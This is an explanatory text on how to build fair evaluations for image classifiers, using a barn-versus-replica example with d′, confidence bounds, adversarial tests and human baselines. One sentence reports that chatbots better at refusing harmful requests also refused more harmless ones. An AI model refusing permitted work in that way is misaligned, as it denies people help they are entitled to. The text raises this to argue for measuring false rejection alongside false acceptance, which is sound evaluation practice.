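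For a barn classifier, which receives a photograph but no question, the tester can black out the building in every photograph and train a model on what remains. If this model can identify which of the new photographs showed barns, the background reveals the answer, and the tester should retake the photographs.

### New replicas and altered pictures

A test should include at least one type of replica that the developers haven't seen. New examples of a familiar type aren't enough, as the nylon masks showed. Once developers have seen the results, the type is no longer secret, so later rounds need new types.

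Adversarial perturbations need a separate test because training against them can make a classifier more likely to ignore real differences between objects. Testers should report the largest change allowed, the attack used and what the attacker knows about the system. They should try to make the system label barns as silos, which is a false rejection, and silos as barns, which is a false acceptance. Random noise of the same size is a useful control. If it causes as many errors as the attack, the system has a more general problem with poor-quality images.

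### Letting the system answer "cannot tell"

A system that must answer "barn" or "not a barn" has to guess when the photograph doesn't show enough to tell. The protocol should also accept "cannot tell", but whether that is a good answer depends on the mix of real barns and replicas and on how serious a mistake would be.

If a wrong label costs £100 and sending someone to look at the building costs £20, the system should answer "cannot tell" whenever its best guess has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The façades described earlier often show sky through an upper window. In the district with 98 barns and 2 façades, a building that shows no sky is a barn with 99.3% probability, so the system should say "barn". In the district with 20 barns and 80 façades, the probability is 43%, so either label would be too risky. Because the right answer for the same photograph depends on the mix of buildings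 and the costs, the developers need to know both before the test.

A system that always answers "cannot tell" never makes a mistake, so the tester should report how often it gives this answer for barns and for each type of replica.

Superficial cues can also reveal which items are undecidable. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined existing sets of questions that have no answer. In part of one set, a simple classifier could identify the unanswerable questions perfectly from their wording. In part of another, traces of the masking used to hide information had the same effect. If a barn tester blurs only the undecidable photographs, a system can learn to say "cannot tell" whenever a photograph is blurred.

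### Sensitivity and d′

The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") measures how well a system separates barns from façades, apart from how strict it is.

Suppose the system gives each photograph a barn score and accepts those above some threshold. Suppose also that the scores of barns and replicas follow two bell curves of equal width. Then d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. If H is the share of genuine objects that the system accepts and F is the share of replicas that it accepts,

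$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here z(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For example, z(0.50) = 0, z(0.95) ≈ 1.64 and z(0.05) ≈ −1.64.

If one system accepts 95% of genuine objects and 50% of replicas, its d′ is 1.64 − 0 = 1.64. If another accepts 95% of both, its d′ is 1.64 − 1.64 = 0, so its answers don't distinguish genuine objects from replicas. A test with no replicas would give both systems a score of 95%.

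Changing the threshold doesn't change d′. With a stricter threshold, the system with a d′ of 1.64 could accept about 79% of genuine objects and 21% of replicas instead.

The same d′ produces different accuracy in different tests. If the tester shows single pictures, half of them genuine, a system with a d′ of 1.64 can be right at most 79% of the time. It can be right 88% of the time if the tester shows both members of a pair side by side and asks which is genuine, because it only has to pick the picture it scores higher. A road camera usually captures one building at a time, so a test for that use should show single pictures.

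The index is infinite if the system accepts no replicas, and a single figure can hide large differences between types of replica. Suppose a system accepts 95% of barns, 5% of painted boards and 95% of three-dimensional façades. Its d′ is 3.29 for the boards and 0 for the façades. If the test contains equal numbers of boards and façades, the system accepts 50% of all replicas and its combined d′ is 1.64, which does not describe its performance on either type.

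### Reporting by type and for the expected mix

The tester should therefore report results for each type of replica separately, as ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires for face spoofs. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) goes further, arguing that nobody can work out why a system got its score without the result for each item. A buyer can also use those results to regroup the replicas to suit a different county.

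Publishing a model's scores as well as its labels would be useful. Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found that removing some of the visual evidence could weaken a model's support for the right answer without changing its answer. If the score for "barn" falls from 6 to 3.1 while "silo" scores 3, the model is still correct, but a slightly worse photograph could make it wrong.

The tester can then recompute the results for the mix of objects the system will meet. For example, the system that accepts 95% of barns, 5% of boards and 95% of façades might be used in a county with 900 barns, 95 boards and 5 façades. It would label 855 barns and about 5 each of the boards and façades "barn", so 98.9% of these labels would be right. If opponents replaced all the boards with façades, the system would accept 95 of the 100 façades, and only 90% of its "barn" labels would be right. A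 tester using only the combined false acceptance rate of 50% would have predicted 94.5% in both cases.

A test made up only of replicas would give a perfect score to a system that rejects everything. Similarly, Desai and colleagues found that chatbots that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Evaluations should therefore report each false acceptance rate alongside the false rejection rate at the same threshold.

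### What no failures in 300 trials can establish

Suppose a system correctly rejects all 300 painted boards in a test. Its true false acceptance rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a rate of 1%, this is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

About one in twenty systems with a false acceptance rate of 1% would pass a test of 300 boards without a mistake. Systems with higher rates would do so less often, so after a perfect result the tester can exclude those rates at 95% confidence, but not a rate just below 1%. The upper limit after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 boards without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

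The calculation requires independent trials. If the tester took 30 photographs of each of ten boards, and the system treats all photographs of the same board alike, there were only ten independent trials. The upper limit is then about 26%.

The trials must also resemble what the system will encounter, and an opponent doesn't choose boards at random. The 1% limit therefore applies to boards like those tested, and is weak evidence of how the system would handle the best board someone could make after reading the results.

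### Comparing people and machines fairly

The protocol also needs results from people. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone warns that people and machines can behave differently for superficial reasons. He distinguishes a system's competence (its underlying knowledge or capacity) from its performance (what it does when tested). Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But in experiments they stare longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, so they may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

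Allowing for such limits can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language instead. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which is better evidence than his failure to speak that he lacked the capacity for language.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer: giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and adapting the task to each when the same task would favour one of them. Tests of object recognition using small pieces cropped from photographs illustrate the third. People's accuracy was almost perfect until the pieces shrank below a certain size, then dropped sharply. Neural networks' accuracy fell gradually, which suggested that they recognise objects differently. But researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. When another team chose pieces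 to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, likewise show that human bias can affect how researchers interpret such experiments.

For the barn test, a fair comparison would match at least these conditions.

1. People should see the photographs that the classifier receives, at the same resolution, and not the buildings themselves.
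2. They should have a similar amount of time. A network that processes a picture in one pass has no exact human equivalent, but Firestone suggests showing the picture to people only briefly. If a system can zoom in and reason for a minute, people should have a minute and a zoom button.
3. They should choose from the same answers. If the only options are "cow", "tractor", "silo" and "barn", most people will call an obvious painted board a barn, because no other label fits better. Adding "not a barn" and "cannot tell" for both people and machines removes this problem.

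*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites evidence that extra demands in a task can hide what a model can do. A model that has to return its answer in a complicated data format may fail because of the format, so the tester should also test the model with one-word answers.

*H-ARC* (2024), a study of human performance on abstract puzzles, warns that average scores can depend on pay, time pressure and who takes part. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That seems suitable for a test with barns, but a test with counterfeit handbags should also include people who authenticate handbags for a living. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that algorithms can repeat a task many times without getting tired. People judging 1,200 photographs will need breaks, or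 the tester can divide the photographs among them.

An evaluation protocol should compare the machine with real people rather than with an imaginary person who never errs. Buckner calls the latter comparison "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. A tester who claims that "any driver would have noticed" should check this with real drivers.

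Testing people and a vision system under the same conditions helps to show whether the system lacks a capacity, but an operator may care only about how well the system performs. If a car brakes for a projected pedestrian, knowing that people would have made the same mistake with the car's camera doesn't help its passengers. The protocol should therefore also test people under their normal conditions, where drivers can move their heads and slow down.

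### Three invented systems

Suppose a tester applies this protocol to three systems, Ash, Birch and Cedar. Each receives one photograph taken from the road. The painted boards are flat and rather crude. Several classifiers and a group of set builders could not tell photographs of the perfect façades from photographs of barns. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 4/255. The table shows how often each system answered "barn", and how often people did when they saw the same photographs.

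| What the photograph shows | Ash | Birch | Cedar | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barns | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Silos and cowsheds | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Painted boards | 5% | 80% | 5% | 3% |
| Perfect façades | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Barns, altered by the attacker | 90% | 90% | 4% | 95% |
| Silos, altered by the attacker | 5% | 5% | 85% | 1% |

**Ash** does badly only on the perfect façades, which people mistake for barns just as often. Its developers may claim that it tells barns from silos, cowsheds and painted boards in photographs taken from the road, but not that it can do so among perfect façades. Its mistakes there are not evidence that it cannot recognise barns, since no person or system could avoid them using only these photographs. An operator who expects such façades needs another sensor or someone to check behind them.

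**Birch** accepts 80% of the painted boards, although people reject nearly all of them in the same photographs. Its d′ for boards is 0.80, compared with 3.29 for Ash. In a county without boards, its labels will be as reliable as Ash's, but in a county with 100 barns and 300 boards, only 28% of its "barn" labels would be right, compared with 86% for Ash. Its developers can say that it tells barns from silos and cowsheds, but they shouldn't say that it recognises barns without adding that it accepts crude imitations.

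To find out why Birch fails, the tester can train a new final step on the encoder's features, using boards and barns that are not in the test. If the new version rejects the boards, that is indirect evidence, on the conditional analysis of capability, that Birch already had the ability. If neither retraining the final step nor using sharper photographs helps, the fault is probably in the encoder.

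Firestone gives an example of a difference between people and networks that remained after this kind of checking. Nine networks tested in 2018 could hardly tell whether two simple shapes were the same or different, even though they chose between the same two answers as people. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million.

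Cedar matches Ash on unaltered photographs, so its developers may make the same claim about those, but not about pictures that somebody could have altered. If a grant office asks farmers to upload photographs, a farmer could alter a picture of a silo and have an 85% chance of getting the money. If the office's own car takes the photographs and sends them straight to Cedar, the farmer would have to tamper with the building or the car, and the office would need a different test for that.

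Cedar's correct answers may depend on faint patterns too. The tester can check this by photographing the same buildings with another camera or by compressing the files. If Cedar's accuracy stays at 95%, its answers probably don't depend on quirks of one camera, though they could still depend on another fragile pattern. If its accuracy falls sharply while people's doesn't, even the claim about unaltered photographs should apply only to the original camera.

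### Are identical fakes unfair, and is a test without them too easy?

A developer could reasonably object if a tester used perfect façades to rank classifiers or to decide which ones can recognise barns, since no system could pass. Combining the façades with the painted boards would also make good and bad systems look more alike. With equal numbers of each, Ash's d′ falls from 3.29 to 1.64 and Birch's from 0.80 to 0.49.

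But the tester is assessing the whole system, including its camera, as well as the classifier. A buyer loses as much money on a perfect façade as on a crude one, and needs to know that the system can't detect the perfect one. Perfect façades also help the tester check for leaks in the test, since no system should reject them much more often than matching barns.

Letting a system answer "cannot tell" makes the test less harsh but doesn't solve the problem. A system that gives this answer for perfect façades must give it equally often for matching barns. In a county with no façades, people would then inspect barns for no reason.

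Leaving out identical fakes can make a test too easy, depending on what the evaluators claim from it. A test of whether a system can tell barns from silos and painted boards doesn't need perfect façades, provided the evaluators state that their claim doesn't cover them. It would be misleading to leave them out and then advertise a system that "recognises barns" to an office whose applicants could build such façades.

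The sceptic is right to worry about who decides that a fake is identical, because a developer could put every replica that fools the system into that category and exclude them all. To prevent this, someone other than the developer should decide before seeing the system's answers, using the earlier check with several classifiers and skilled people. The report should state how many replicas were judged identical and give their results in a separate row. If a later classifier can distinguish some of those façades from barns, the tester can move them to the main test and rescore the old systems.
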